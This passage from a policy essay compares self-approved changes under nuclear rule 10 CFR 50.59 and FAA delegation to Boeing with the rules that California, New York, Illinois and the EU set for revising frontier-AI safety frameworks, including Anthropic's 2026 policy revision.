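Even after a penalty, the plant must either restore the valve's original closing time or apply for a license amendment to keep the slower one. Meanwhile, the NRC can let the reactor run if the added risk is small. It can demand a shutdown if the plant no longer provides adequate protection, or if the violation shows that the licensee's controls are too poor to trust.

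A late approval does not necessarily cancel the violation. For plants under construction, the NRC states that if its inspectors discover an unplanned change, they will normally record a violation even if the agency later approves the change. Without such a rule, a firm could build first and apply only if an inspector noticed, and at worst it would have to file the application it should have made at the start.

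If the NRC refuses the late application, the plant has to undo the change. Under one arrangement for new reactors, a builder can ask to make a physical change while the NRC is still considering the amendment. If the NRC has no objection, the builder may go ahead, but it must promise to restore the approved design if the agency refuses the amendment or the builder withdraws the application. If the builder doesn't restore the design in time, the NRC can issue an order, impose a fine, or do both.

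Undoing a change may cost much more than a fine. Restoring a valve setting could take an afternoon, but removing a large component might require a long shutdown and expose workers to radiation. The regulator then has a reason to accept equipment it would have rejected before installation, because removing it is also risky. The firm benefits from having gone ahead without approval, even if it pays a penalty.

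Sometimes the firm using the changed equipment did not make the decision. Many plants store spent fuel in casks designed by another company, which holds the NRC certificate for them. That company can change the design without NRC approval under 10 CFR 72.48, a rule much like 50.59, and the plants can then adopt the change. Under an August 2025 addition listed on the NRC's *Enforcement Policy* (2025) page, the NRC will not take action against a plant whose only fault was to adopt a change that the cask company had wrongly approved. This puts the sanction on the firm that made the decision, but it also gives plants less reason to check the cask company's reasoning.

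### Suspending or ending delegated authority

The FAA can fine a company, and it can also suspend or terminate the company's authority to make approvals, called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA's 2016 order has a separate chapter on suspension and termination, with procedures for documenting and coordinating a decision, notifying the company and hearing an appeal.

The FAA can suspend a company for missing a deadline as well as for a bad approval. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), a company that missed the October 2026 deadline for its revised procedures manual could face suspension, but its FAA team could decide against it, and the agency could grant an extension for a valid reason. If the FAA team cannot approve the manual by the team's own deadline, its leader must start the suspension process and consult the FAA's ODA office about next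 steps, so a company might face suspension partly because its FAA team was slow.

The FAA can also take back a single function and leave the rest of the authorization in place, as it did when it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for certain aircraft.

### The penalties against Boeing

| Date | FAA action | Sum or scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Settlement on compliance and quality control | $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing missed its obligations |
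| 2019 | FAA takes over certificates | All new 737 MAX aircraft |
| 2022 | FAA takes over certificates | All new 787 aircraft |
| February 2021 | Deferred penalties under the 2015 settlement | $5.4 million |
| February 2021 | Settlement of two cases involving pressure on unit members | $1.21 million |
| September 2025 | Proposed fines, partly for pressure on a unit member | $3,139,319, which Boeing paid in January 2026 |
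| 29 September 2025 | Partial return of certificate authority | Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | Full return of certificate authority | All new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

In the 2015 settlement, Boeing promised to improve its certification and quality control work. Fortune (2015) reported that the company could owe up to $24 million more over the next five years if it did not. The FAA could therefore penalize missed targets without opening a new case for each one, and Boeing had agreed not to appeal.

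The FAA (2021) collected $5.4 million of this, less than a quarter of the maximum. Boeing had missed some of its targets, and some managers had not given enough priority to compliance. Boeing paid another $1.21 million to settle two cases about its ODA. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had set up its unit improperly and that unit members had faced undue pressure or interference. The other involved similar treatment of unit members during an airworthiness inspection, along with a failure to follow quality control procedures.

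The FAA (2025) found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. On 12 September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for this and other violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The other violations included hundreds of breaches of the quality system and presenting two unairworthy aircraft for certificates.

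Tolomia reports in *Boeing Paid $3.1M FAA Safety Fine Without Public Disclosure* that Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026. The FAA had announced the fines when it proposed them, so other manufacturers already knew what such violations might cost. But until the payment became public months later, they did not know whether Boeing had negotiated the sum down, as companies often try to do.

The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority to set these fines. But the total penalty was a small part of the price of one 737 MAX, which sells for tens of millions of dollars. The FAA did not say in its announcement how much of the penalty was for the pressure on the unit member. In 2021 the agency had said the 2020 certification law would let it impose larger fines for such pressure. Even a larger maximum fine per violation may be small compared with the value of delivering an aircraft on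 time.

### Taking back the certificates

After the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority, FAA inspectors made the final check on each aircraft, so a Boeing manager could no longer get a 737 MAX certified by pressuring a colleague. The FAA also did not have to decide how large a fine to impose. Boeing bore the inconvenience until it persuaded the agency that its own checks were reliable, which took about seven years for the 737 MAX and four for the 787.

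The FAA returned Boeing's certification authority in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Their findings were similar, and the FAA returned full authority in July 2026 (Funk, 2026).

The alternating weeks were a sensible trial because the FAA could compare Boeing's results with its own on the same production lines. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so its staff had good reason to be careful. The trial was a better test of whether Boeing's inspectors could find faults than of whether they would resist pressure once the comparison ended. The FAA could repeat the trial for a few unannounced weeks each year.

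Taking back the final check also could not prevent mistakes earlier in production. FAA inspectors were already issuing the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft when a panel flew off a nearly new one in January 2024. The FAA then capped production at 38 of these aircraft a month, and it had raised the cap to 47 by the summer of 2026. A production cap limits a manufacturer's monthly earnings, and enforcing it takes far fewer people than inspecting each aircraft.

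Nuclear plants face no close equivalent to losing one delegated function. Section 50.59 applies to everyone with an operating licence, so the NRC would presumably have to issue an order modifying a plant's licence to take away its freedom to approve changes. Fines are easier to match to a single mistake, but withdrawing approval authority is a better response when the regulator no longer trusts the people who will make the next decision.

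### When a sanction deters

A firm that cares only about money has a reason to obey if the expected sanction is larger than the gain from breaking the rule:

*p* × *S* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the violation, *S* is what the sanction costs the firm, and *G* is what the firm gains.

If a plant can save $1 million by wrongly deciding that a change needs no amendment, and inspectors have a 2 per cent chance of catching the error, the sanction would have to cost the plant more than $50 million to outweigh the saving, since 0.02 × $50 million is $1 million. A 2 per cent chance is fairly generous, because inspectors who read 18 of 1,440 determinations at random have about a 1 per cent chance of reading any particular one.

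A fine of $372,240 for one day's violation has an expected cost of about $7,400. The NRC would have to impose the maximum daily fine for 135 days for the total to pass $50 million. The law allows this if the violation lasts that long, but the agency does not intend its fines to put a licensee out of business or make it harder for the licensee to operate safely. The NRC does not normally impose a fine for a level IV violation.

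Undoing the change also costs money. If it costs $5 million and the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the expected cost is $100,000, which is still too little to deter the plant. At 25 per cent, the expected cost is $1.25 million, which gives the plant a reason to apply for the amendment even if the NRC never fines it. More inspection can therefore deter violations that a regulator could not realistically deter with larger fines.

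This calculation applies to a firm that breaks the rule on purpose. An engineer who sincerely thinks a valve change is trivial isn't weighing the chance of a fine. Sanctions can still reduce such mistakes by giving managers a reason to pay for training and second checks, in which case *G* is the money saved by skipping them. But heavy penalties can also discourage staff from reporting their own errors, which lowers *p*. The NRC's lenient treatment of low-level violations makes more sense given this risk, because a plant that finds and fixes a mistake usually has little to fear from recording it.

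### Can the regulator afford to withdraw the authority?

If the plant lost the right to approve its own changes, the delays might cost it $60 million. With a 2 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost is $1.2 million, which is more than the $1 million gain. But if the plant's managers think there is only an even chance that the regulator would carry out the threat, the expected cost falls to $600,000, which is too little to deter them.

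A firm may have good reason to doubt that a regulator will withdraw its delegated authority. Regulators delegate decisions partly because they lack the staff to make them, and a regulator that withdraws the authority has to do the work itself. When the FAA began to return Boeing's authority to issue certificates, it said that its inspectors would have more time to watch production. For years they had spent time on Boeing's final checks that they might have used to find defects earlier in the factory.

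The timing of Boeing's renewal also supports this objection. The FAA renewed the company's ODA for three years in May 2025, four months before it proposed the fines that covered pressure on a unit member. The FAA may have concluded that Boeing had improved since the violations, which had ended more than a year earlier. But when a manufacturer grants most of the design approvals for its own aircraft, the agency can hardly end the authorization without stopping much of the company's work.

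The certificates show that a regulator can still withdraw part of a delegation. The FAA took back one function for two aircraft types and kept it for years, though this took a substantial amount of inspectors' time. A company is more likely to believe a threat to withdraw one function than a threat to end its whole authorization.

The NRC could do something similar at a single plant. Taking over every screening there would be a lot of work, but a reactor produces only about five full evaluations a year, so the NRC could require a plant with a poor record to submit those for approval. It could also send inspectors to read more of the plant's screenings, since the plant might otherwise avoid the requirement by screening more changes out.

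## Two cases in which the check came late

A regulator can penalize a wrong decision only after someone notices it. At two American nuclear plants, Millstone Unit 1 and San Onofre, wrong decisions went unnoticed for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then had to ask whether its rule or its inspections had failed.

### Millstone and the rewriting of the rule

In 1995 it came to light that Millstone Unit 1 had conducted refuelling outages outside its design basis, meaning that its safety analysis report did not cover what the plant was doing. To analyse refuelling, engineers have to assume, for example, how much hot fuel the crew will move into the storage pool and how soon after shutdown. If the crew moves more fuel, or moves it sooner, the pool may still cool the fuel adequately, but nobody has shown that it will.

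Because a departure from the safety report counts as a change under 50.59, the NRC's chairman questioned how the rule was working, and the agency's staff began to review the whole process. Thompson (1997) reported the results to the commissioners in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*.

Much of the trouble came from the rule's wording, which NRC staff and licensees read differently. Many plants relied on industry guidance from 1989 that the NRC had never endorsed. Staff held, for instance, that any increase in the radiological consequences of an accident above the figure in the safety report needed approval. The industry guidance allowed some increases, so a plant could follow it carefully and still break the rule.

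The safety reports were also out of date. Thompson acknowledged that the requirement to update them had not been implemented or enforced well enough to capture all new analyses. If a plant added equipment to meet a new safety requirement but left it out of the report, staff could later alter that equipment without a 50.59 review. Inspections in 1996 and 1997 found many differences between plants and their reports.

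Staff had concerns about only a small subset of the situations that licensees evaluate, and they believed the process preserved safety margins when plants followed it properly. Thompson proposed issuing clearer guidance first and considering a rule change later.

In March 1998 the commissioners decided to change the rule and told staff to allow "minimal" increases in probability or consequences, meaning increases larger than negligible. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, reported that staff had tried to put a number on "minimal" but could not find one that suited all accidents and malfunctions. Travers added that in a qualitative evaluation, nobody could distinguish a minimal increase from a negligible one in practice. The inspectors who complained in 2016 that the term was vague were asking for precision that staff had already failed to provide.

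The final rule appeared in October 1999, four years after the chairman's first memo. It gave plants more freedom, even though it began with one plant's departure from its safety analysis. But a strict threshold that much of the industry did not accept was hard to enforce. The new definitions at least settled what counted as a change, although they could not help with a practice that nobody recognises as one.

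### What Edison decided at San Onofre

San Onofre, in southern California, had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, each with two steam generators. These are heat exchangers about 65 feet tall. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them, and the steam drives the turbines. The tube walls also contain radioactivity.

The original generators were wearing out. The plant's operator, Southern California Edison, planned to replace them at an expected cost of about $680 million and hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the new ones. In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would install them under 50.59. This was normal practice, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's inquiry into the case, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014). Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them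 under the rule and 6 after a licence amendment.

Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, compared with 9,350 in the old ones, and a different design of the bars that limit vibration. Edison's staff screened the replacement, found possible adverse effects and wrote a full evaluation, but the evaluation covered only three changes in methods of analysis. They marked the seven criteria on physical changes as not applicable and concluded that the eighth, on methods, did not require an amendment. Edison decided that it needed amendments only for related changes to the technical specifications, such as the criteria for repairing tubes.

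Most of the later argument was over one of the three changes. Edison had used the computer program ABAQUS for a stress analysis instead of ANSYS, the program named in the safety report. Edison treated this as a change within a method, which the rule allows if the results are essentially the same, and noted that sample results from the two programs agreed to within 1 per cent.

### What inspectors saw in 2009

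Three inspectors from the NRC's Region IV office visited San Onofre from 24 August to 4 September 2009, just before installation began at Unit 2. Their check came early enough to delay the installation, but more than a year after Edison's failures to verify the design. Those failures dated from January and April 2008, according to the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in October 2015.

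The team chose the Unit 2 package as one of 35 items to review. Its main reviewer had come to the job straight from college, was on about their second 50.59 inspection, and spent two or three days on the package. The procedure allowed 172 to 212 hours for the whole inspection, or five to six hours an item, so the Unit 2 generators received several times the average review time. The team recorded no findings. Two later teams at Unit 3 did not include its generators in their samples.

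After the plant closed, the Inspector General's office asked two NRC branch chiefs to read the package. They found unsupported general statements, such as a claim that the new materials were a "vast improvement". They also found that Edison had redone some analyses to show that the equipment still met its requirements, a step that should have led to a full evaluation under the industry guidance. One branch chief would have told Edison in 2009 that its documentation was inadequate, and thought Edison might have had time to improve it before installation.

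The Inspector General's own staff compared the package with the updated safety report and found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that Edison had not listed in its screening. After seeing some of these changes, the inspector from 2009 would now expect a justification and would issue a violation if Edison had none.

These later readers had the advantage of knowing that the generators had failed. The 2009 team had questioned Edison's engineers, which the later readers could not do, and one NRC staff member suggested that the engineers might have given a satisfactory answer at the time. But finding the 14 omissions required only comparing two documents, both available in 2009.

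Headquarters had also missed its chance to check. Its project managers were supposed to review each safety report update within 90 days and consider the plant's 50.59 summary as part of that review. San Onofre filed six updates between 2001 and 2011, but the NRC could document reviews of only two, and neither mentioned 50.59 changes. Across the 21 plants that the NRC Office of the Inspector General checked, only two reviews mentioned them. Headquarters had therefore read the summaries inconsistently for years before the practice was due to end in 2016, which weakens any argument that the agency lost an effective check when it stopped.

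### The leak and what it cost

One of Unit 3's new generators had run for 11 months when operators found a leak in it on 31 January 2012 and shut the reactor down. More than 100 tubes had worn significantly by rubbing against each other. Eight failed pressure tests, so they could have given way in some accidents. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling, and a planned inspection there found unexpected wear too.

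Edison estimated that the leak gave a member of the public a dose of about 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). Dapas, Dean and Tracy headed the NRC offices that carried out the agency's own review.

The financial harm was much larger. In June 2013 Edison announced that both reactors would close for good, about nine years before their licences expired. The CPUC, California's utility regulator, had considered in a draft of its *Order Instituting Investigation Regarding San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* whether to remove all the plant's costs from customers' rates.

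The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design. It rated the violation white at Unit 3 and green at Unit 2, where the same failure had not led to a leak. Edison received one minor violation for the 50.59 evaluation itself.

### Had the change needed an amendment?

NRC officials disagreed about this for three years, and their successive reviews did not settle it.

| Review | Was an amendment needed? | What had the 2009 inspectors missed? |
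|---|---|---|
| NRC special inspection team, 2012 | Not for the switch to ABAQUS; no explicit overall answer | An inadequate justification for the switch |
| NRC Office of the Inspector General, October 2014 | Unknown; "no assurance" that the 2009 conclusion was right | At least 14 unlisted method changes and several unsupported conclusions |
| Dapas and colleagues, March 2015 | No | Documentation problems that had no bearing on the cause of the leak |
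| NRC director's decision, October 2015 | No | One minor violation; other possible shortcomings left unresolved |

The special team first objected that Edison had not shown that the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this use. Inspectors closed the issue in November 2012 because the NRC had accepted the program in "similar" applications elsewhere. But the rule requires approval for the "intended" application, and the inspector who did the work later agreed that this approach was probably flawed. Region IV replied that the NRC had accepted ABAQUS for a comparable analysis when it licensed the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, and that this was enough.

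Edison maintained that ABAQUS was a revision of an existing method, not a new one. The NRC cited Edison for this, but the position was reasonable, because the acting head of the agency's reactor office read the rule the same way. The NRC also investigated an allegation that an Edison employee had wilfully given inspectors incomplete information, but did not substantiate it.

The 14 missing method changes were harder to resolve. Edison might have screened them out properly, in which case the rule did not require it to keep a record. In August 2014 the reactor office told the Inspector General's staff that it did not have enough information, and its acting head could not conclude whether Edison had needed an amendment.

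Fourteen months later, the director's decision on a petition from Friends of the Earth stated that Edison's conclusion was consistent with 50.59. The environmental group had wanted the NRC to order Edison to apply for an amendment. But the board that reviewed the petition had decided that settling the Inspector General's additional points was not worth more work. That was a sensible use of staff time, since both reactors were closed, but it means that "no" is well supported only for the evaluations that inspectors had examined, so the Inspector General's less satisfying answer fits the evidence better.

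Dapas and colleagues planned to notify licensees of these mistakes, and the NRC issued the notice in April 2016 as a regulatory issue summary. They planned to stress that a screening must address every applicable change in the safety report, and that even a simple hand calculation can count as a method of evaluation. The staff also planned to correct a misleading sentence in the industry guidance that Edison had quoted, although the sentence had not caused the shortcomings. Besides training inspectors, they set up a group to improve headquarters reviews of the change summaries, about a year and a half before those reviews were due to end.

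### A classification error and a design error

Even if Edison had listed and justified all 14 method changes, the tubes would still have worn out. A design error had made the flow of steam and water inside the generators harsher than Edison and Mitsubishi expected. The flow made the tubes vibrate until they struck each other.

A firm makes a classification error when it approves a change itself that it should have sent to the regulator. It makes a design error when the equipment will not work as intended. Either error can occur without the other. For example, a plant may be entitled to approve a new pump itself even though the pump turns out to be a bad one. The NRC's quality rules deal with design errors and require people other than the original designers to check the work. A plant is supposed to finish that check before it applies 50.59.

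At San Onofre, even the test for changed methods did not apply to the faulty calculation, because the safety report did not describe how engineers had modelled the flow in the original generators. An inspector on the special team explained that Edison's method could not legally count as a departure from one that the report did not contain. A complete and correct 50.59 review could therefore have missed the most important method.

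A former deputy head of Region IV thought the two errors were connected. In the deputy's view, the poor design had increased the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally, so the change had met one of the criteria all along and needed an amendment. Some colleagues replied that the NRC should judge Edison by what the company could have known when it made the decision. They had the stronger argument about blame, but the former deputy had identified a weakness in the rule. Engineers who ask whether a new design increases risk will usually rely on the same calculations that produced the design. If those calculations are wrong, the classification will also be wrong, but the file will still look consistent.

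### What an earlier check could have caught

A careful inspector in 2009 could have made Edison produce better documents or perhaps apply for an amendment. NRC officials disagreed about whether an amendment review would have exposed the faulty flow model. A former head of Region IV called the generators "basically unlicensable" and thought that reviewers would have questioned the 95 per cent limit Edison accepted for void fraction, the share of steam by volume in the mixture around the tubes. No other plant went above 90 per cent. The region's later deputy head doubted that a review would have helped, since reviewers may accept a model's output without finding a mistake in the model.

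Even without finding that mistake, a reviewer could have asked why one plant was so far from the rest, though it is less certain that the question would have changed anything. The former deputy head of Region IV believed that Edison knew some of its flow calculations looked wrong and accepted them on engineering judgement, while a branch chief in the same office thought that Edison could not have predicted the failure. The NRC's engineers might have accepted the same answer that Edison's did. A review in 2007 could have changed the drawings, but by late 2009 the generators were finished and a review could only have kept them out of the plant.

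An independent calculation had a better chance of finding the problem. After the leak, an NRC researcher on the special team modelled the generators separately and got results that did not match Edison's. The researcher already knew that something was wrong, which makes a discrepancy easier to find. Still, the calculation tested the design directly, and Edison could have commissioned one in 2008 without involving the regulator.

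### When a late review still protects people

Late review works best when the harm develops slowly or the firm can undo the change. Millstone could alter its refuelling practice before the next outage. In 1997 NRC staff proposed a similar approach for other plants found to be running with a condition that needed approval. These plants would normally be allowed to keep running if the necessary equipment worked and they applied for an amendment within days. After a shutdown, they could not restart until they had corrected the condition or obtained approval.

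At San Onofre the tubes wore down over months, and the leak was small enough for operators to shut the reactor down safely. Leak detection and a prompt shutdown protected the people nearby, not anyone's review of the 50.59 file. They were also lucky that no serious accident strained the eight weakest tubes before the shutdown. The damage was permanent for Edison and its customers, so a change that is reversible in terms of public safety can still be ruinous for those who pay for it.

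The record also has to survive and contain the information the reviewer needs. Edison's package survived, but it did not show whether staff had considered and dismissed the 14 method changes or overlooked them.

Finally, a reviewer can catch a fault only if it is visible in what they read. The missing methods were visible there, but the flaw in the flow model was not, and a larger inspection sample or a heavier fine for bad paperwork would not have revealed it.

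The former head of Region IV suggested removing major reactor components from 50.59. Dapas and colleagues concluded that the rule should stay as it was, since the need for approval depends on how a change affects the basis of the licence, not on its size or complexity. That is a fair account of the rule, but none of the eight criteria covers how hard a change would be to undo. The NRC had known about the San Onofre project for more than three years before installation and could have sent specialists to examine the design without requiring an amendment. In 2015, its staff took a partial step in this direction when they began revising inspection procedures to flag major modifications that technical experts might need to review before the plant operates with them.

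## Filing duties for changes to AI safety frameworks

An AI developer can change its safety framework without any regulator's approval, whether it is correcting a date or withdrawing a promise to stop training dangerous models. Every framework revision is therefore a self-approved change. Lawmakers have let developers keep this freedom so far, but require them to publish their changes and explain some of them.

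California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and the European Union has a voluntary code that helps developers comply with a binding act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of the most capable models.

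### What California requires

California's governor approved *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these are developers with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

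Such a developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. According to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, the framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft, how it responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also describe how the company revisits and updates the framework.

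The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it as needed. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

If a developer raises the capability threshold at which it adds stronger safeguards on 1 March, and releases a model under the new threshold on 5 March, it can wait until 31 March to publish the new text and its reasons. This deadline is much shorter than the two years a nuclear plant has to submit a summary of its changes, but the developer will have already used the new threshold to decide on a release before anyone outside the company can object to it. The developer must also publish a report with each new model summarising the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but the 5 March report would be based on a framework that nobody outside the company had read.

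Under SB 53, a developer publishes the new text of its framework on its own website and does not have to send it to the state. State officials have to find the change online, as the public does. The developer does have to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework. Such a statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large.

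Penalising a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to delete commitments that become inconvenient. Breaking a commitment risks a penalty, while deleting it only requires publishing a justification, which is little burden, so any competent lawyer would recommend deleting it. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, cannot rewrite the eight criteria when it finds them inconvenient. In California, the duty to justify a change, and whatever criticism follows, is the main restraint on a developer that wants to lower its own standard.

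### Who decides what is material

SB 53 does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper points out. A framework might include the sentence "We will not release a model above level 3 until two outside teams have tested it." Changing "outside" to "independent" looks stylistic, but it might allow testing by a team that the developer owns. Changing "two" to "one" halves the number of teams. Changing "will not" to "do not expect to" turns a commitment into a forecast. The developer could also keep the sentence and redefine level 3 in an appendix, which might weaken the commitment more than any of the other edits.

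The developer first decides which of these edits are material. If it decides that an edit is not material, it can post the new wording without a justification, and SB 53 does not require it to record the reasons for that decision. Under the nuclear industry's guidance, even a trivial change usually gets a brief entry in the screening file. The attorney general could later argue that the edit was material, and a court would then have to decide what "material" means.

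A developer could also weaken a commitment in stages, with each edit too small to count. In 1999, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same worry about many minimal increases in risk.

Outsiders have one advantage over nuclear inspectors. Because the framework is public, anyone who saved the old version can quickly compare it with the new one and see every altered word, rather than relying on a sample. But SB 53 does not require the developer to keep old versions online, so the comparison depends on someone having saved a copy. The developer may also redact passages to protect trade secrets or security. Much of what decides whether a model passes, such as the test questions and pass marks, may be in internal documents that the framework only mentions.

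A comparison therefore reveals more when the framework is more specific. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks. Under the law, as the guide describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, and gives government bodies the means to verify the results. A developer with a detailed framework will have to explain changes fairly often, but if California accepts a page of general principles, the developer can change almost anything it does without modifying its framework.

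### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed considerably from California's SB 53. According to the accounting firm KPMG, New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and the legislature then passes them separately as "chapter amendments". Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act under such an agreement in December 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and closely aligned New York's law with California's.

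California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now have largely the same scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. From 1 January 2027, New York will require the same annual review from large developers as California does, and the same justification within 30 days. But Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the remaining differences may affect companies trying to comply with both laws.

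New York differs in setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers will register with it through a portal. The office can make rules, so it could specify which framework modifications are material before any court has to. New York also sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, $3 million instead of $1 million.

Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, now Public Act 104-0538. The engrossed bill, the version the Senate sent to the House, copies California's wording on annual review and justification almost exactly, and it does not define a material modification either. Under that text, the duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, so no developer would owe Illinois a justification before then. The maximum penalties match New York's. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that many of the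 more onerous requirements apply only to large developers. The framework requirement is one of these, so a small company with a very capable model would not need a framework.

The engrossed bill also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027, listing their names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Developers must renew the statement every year and whenever that information changes materially, and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they do not. A developer would therefore have to notify the state if it moved its head office, but would only have to publish the change on its own website if it halved its safety testing.

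Another provision could remove the framework duty altogether. The agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets four conditions, and complying with a designated one counts as complying with the Illinois act. The conditions cover incident reporting, outside audits and the general aim of reducing catastrophic risk, but none mentions publishing framework changes or giving reasons for them. If Congress passed a law with strong incident reporting but no duty to justify framework changes, a developer might be able to satisfy the Illinois act without explaining its changes.

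AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is reasonable, since a legislature that had fixed capability thresholds in 2023 would probably have chosen badly. The laws also hold developers to their safety commitments, as the paper says, but only while those commitments stay in the framework, and all three states let developers remove them.

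### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to include a changelog with every update to their frameworks. The changelog must describe how and why the framework has changed and give a version number and date. Because this applies to every update, developers don't have to decide whether a change is material enough to explain.

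The developer must also give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate or that the developer is not following it.

The Code requires less public disclosure than SB 53. A signatory has to publish a summary of its framework only so far as this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. So the AI Office may hold a changelog listing edits that the same company treated as immaterial in California and never explained there. Comparing the changelog with the company's California disclosures would show which changes it considers material, but only the AI Office is sure to have both.

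Signing the Code is voluntary, and breaching it is not itself an offence. The binding duties are in the EU's AI Act, and developers can show compliance with them by following the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

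While SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor recommending that the state avoid duplicating the Code, which it said already set requirements similar to many of those under discussion. The two regimes are similar in requiring developers to have a framework, but they differ on changes to one. Of the two, only California requires developers to publish the new text, and only the EU requires a reason for every edit.

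| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315, engrossed bill | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the change determination | None required | None required | None required | Changelog for every update, with version number and date |
| Summary for outsiders | New text and justification online within 30 days of a material modification | Same as California | Same as California | Update to the AI Office within five business days; public summary only where needed |
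| Sampling by the regulator | None scheduled; the attorney general can investigate | None scheduled; a state office oversees developers | None scheduled; a yearly outside audit | None scheduled; the AI Office can demand documents |
| Maximum sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
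| Who decides whether a change is material | The developer, unless the attorney general sues | The developer, unless the state office makes a rule | The developer, unless the attorney general sues | Nobody has to, since every update needs a changelog |

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, issued the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, the company had promised to pause if a model became dangerously capable before the matching safeguards were ready. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to do this on its own. The new version also separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

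Anthropic explained its reasons in the announcement. Tests of dangerous capabilities had often produced ambiguous results, so it was hard to convince anyone that a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to implement the strongest safeguards in the old policy, particularly security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe.

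This justification is much better than a line about reflecting best practice. Anthropic said plainly which commitment it was giving up and admitted that part of its original plan had not worked, so a reader can dispute each reason. Some of the reasons are weak. If tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, that is at least as good an argument for more caution as for less. The difficulty of building the safeguards is also an odd reason to remove the promise, because Anthropic made the promise for exactly the case in which the safeguards were not ready.

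The argument about competitors is stronger. Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the promise in 2023, but it could fairly say that it had expected governments to bind them by now.

Anthropic keeps a public page that lists the versions of the policy and what changed in each. A marked-up comparison would not have helped much for this revision, because the company rewrote most of the document. Readers who wanted to know what had been removed had to trust Anthropic's summary or compare the two versions themselves. The biggest removal was also the most widely discussed, so it was easy to find.

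SB 53 probably didn't require any of this explanation. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. On that reading, the 30-day duty applies only to the compliance framework. A developer could then keep a modest legal framework that hardly ever changes and revise its more ambitious promises as it likes. The ban on false statements would still cover whatever a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including outside the legal framework, but openly withdrawing a promise wouldn't violate it.

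### Revisions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

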